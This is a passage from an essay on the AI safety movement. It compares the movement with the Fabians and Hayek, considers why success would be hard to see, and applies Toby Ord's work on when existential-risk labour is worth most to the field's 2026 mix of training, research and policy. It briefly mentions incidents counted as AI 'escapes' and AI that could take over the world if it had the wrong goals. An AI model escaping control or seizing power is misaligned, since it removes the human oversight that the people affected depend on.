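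A more serious difference is that AI safety has to solve a technical problem as well as persuade people. When parliament voted to nationalise the railways, ministers knew how to do it. Nobody yet knows how to comply with a law requiring every superintelligence to be aligned. AI safety could therefore win every vote and still fail, or succeed without winning any if researchers found a cheap method of alignment that companies were glad to use. This difference matters less to people who want a ban, because officials can close a data centre without knowing how to align a machine, although they would still need a way to detect secret data centres.

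The last difference is that success in AI safety would be hard to see. A Fabian could visit a free hospital, but if AI safety succeeds, the result is a disaster that does not happen, and people will see the same thing if the danger was never real. Leicht contrasts this with road safety, where campaigners can count deaths and change their demands when the number stops falling. A lower risk of extinction, he writes, "doesn't feel like a win". Frazier thought that history might remember people in AI safety as brave forecasters, as enemies of progress, or as a joke like the people who worried about the millennium bug. But programmers spent years repairing old software before 2000, and when very little went wrong on the day, many people concluded that there had been nothing to repair.

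But the older movements partly had this problem too. Hayek's great fear was that central planning would end in tyranny. Britain did not become a tyranny, and nobody can say whether that was because people listened to him or because he was wrong. We can still identify the year a British government adopted his movement's policies. We can use the same markers to judge whether governments have adopted the AI safety movement's demands, but not whether the world is safer.

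A critic could fairly reply that voters who supported the free-market economists eventually saw benefits, including lower inflation, and that this helped the policies last. Voters who support AI safety may see only higher costs and delayed products. The new reporting laws could help a little by making it possible to count serious incidents, much as campaigners count road deaths. But the count may be hard to interpret, because it could rise just because companies got better at noticing incidents, and even a hundred small escapes might not help much in estimating the chance of an enormous one.

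### Ord's test

Toby Ord proposed a way to think about early and late work that does not depend on the Fabians or Hayek. His 2014 paper, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, examines how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it.

Ord begins with what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that engineers built another kind, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Other things being equal, then, work on a specific danger is better done when the danger is close. He thought this could easily make specific research done in 2014 worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

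Some other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. An hour spent recruiting in a movement's first years might bring in a hundred hours of other people's work, because recruits find more recruits. Changing direction sooner saves more effort, and a skill learned early is useful for longer. Some research also has to go through many stages in sequence, so adding people at the end won't finish it in time. Ord was least sure about this last point.

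If Ord is right, a field should mostly grow and set its course early on, and later mostly do direct work on the danger. In 2026, AI safety was doing a good deal of all three.

| Kind of work | When it is worth most, according to Ord | Examples from AI safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Early | Fellowships that may train more than 2,000 people; the largest funder nearly tripling its commitments |
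| Course setting | Early | The disputes over a pause and a mass movement |
| Self-improvement | Early | Experienced researchers mentoring newcomers |
| Research in many stages | Early enough to finish | Basic research on alignment |
| Direct work on a specific danger | Late | Testing new models, fixing weaknesses after escapes, drafting bills |

The most common kind of work is hard to identify. More than half of the 1,100 people in the 2025 head count did technical research, which suggests a field at a late stage. But trainees may have outnumbered those workers in 2026, which suggests an early one. Many trainees also do research during their fellowships, so the same hour can count as both growth and direct work. Ord allowed for this overlap in 2014, when he wrote that some early research is worth doing mainly because it makes a subject respectable and attracts people to it. "Concrete Problems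 in AI Safety" made AI safety respectable and attracted people to it in 2016.

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord wrote that people in the field might be betting on powerful AI arriving early, rather than just preparing for the possibility, but that it was "hard to know the full portfolio of work". He suspected that they undervalued projects that take five years or more to have an effect, such as founding an organisation, training students or building a movement. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. By this he meant, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that was doubling the pace of science. On that estimate, a book that needs five years to have an effect would keep about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

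Others in the field reply that AI would be most dangerous if it arrived early, and that preparations for an early arrival are usually still useful if it comes later. Ord sees a risk in some of these preparations. If 2035 comes without a transformation, people may stop trusting those who warned of one, and the field may have lost much of its influence by the time it needs it.

His test also depends on how near the danger is, not on how long the field has existed. In 2014 he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, which would make 2026 early or near the middle. His median date for transformative AI is now 2038, which puts 2026 halfway between his first essay, in 2014, and that date. But he gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. Within that range, the share of the time between 2014 and its arrival that has already passed could be anywhere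 from 11%, if it arrives in 100 years, to 80%, if it arrives in 3.

The same uncertainty applies to people who joined the field in 2026. A trainee who needs three years to become useful will be ready in 2029. That is two years after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher, but nine years before Ord's median date for transformative AI.
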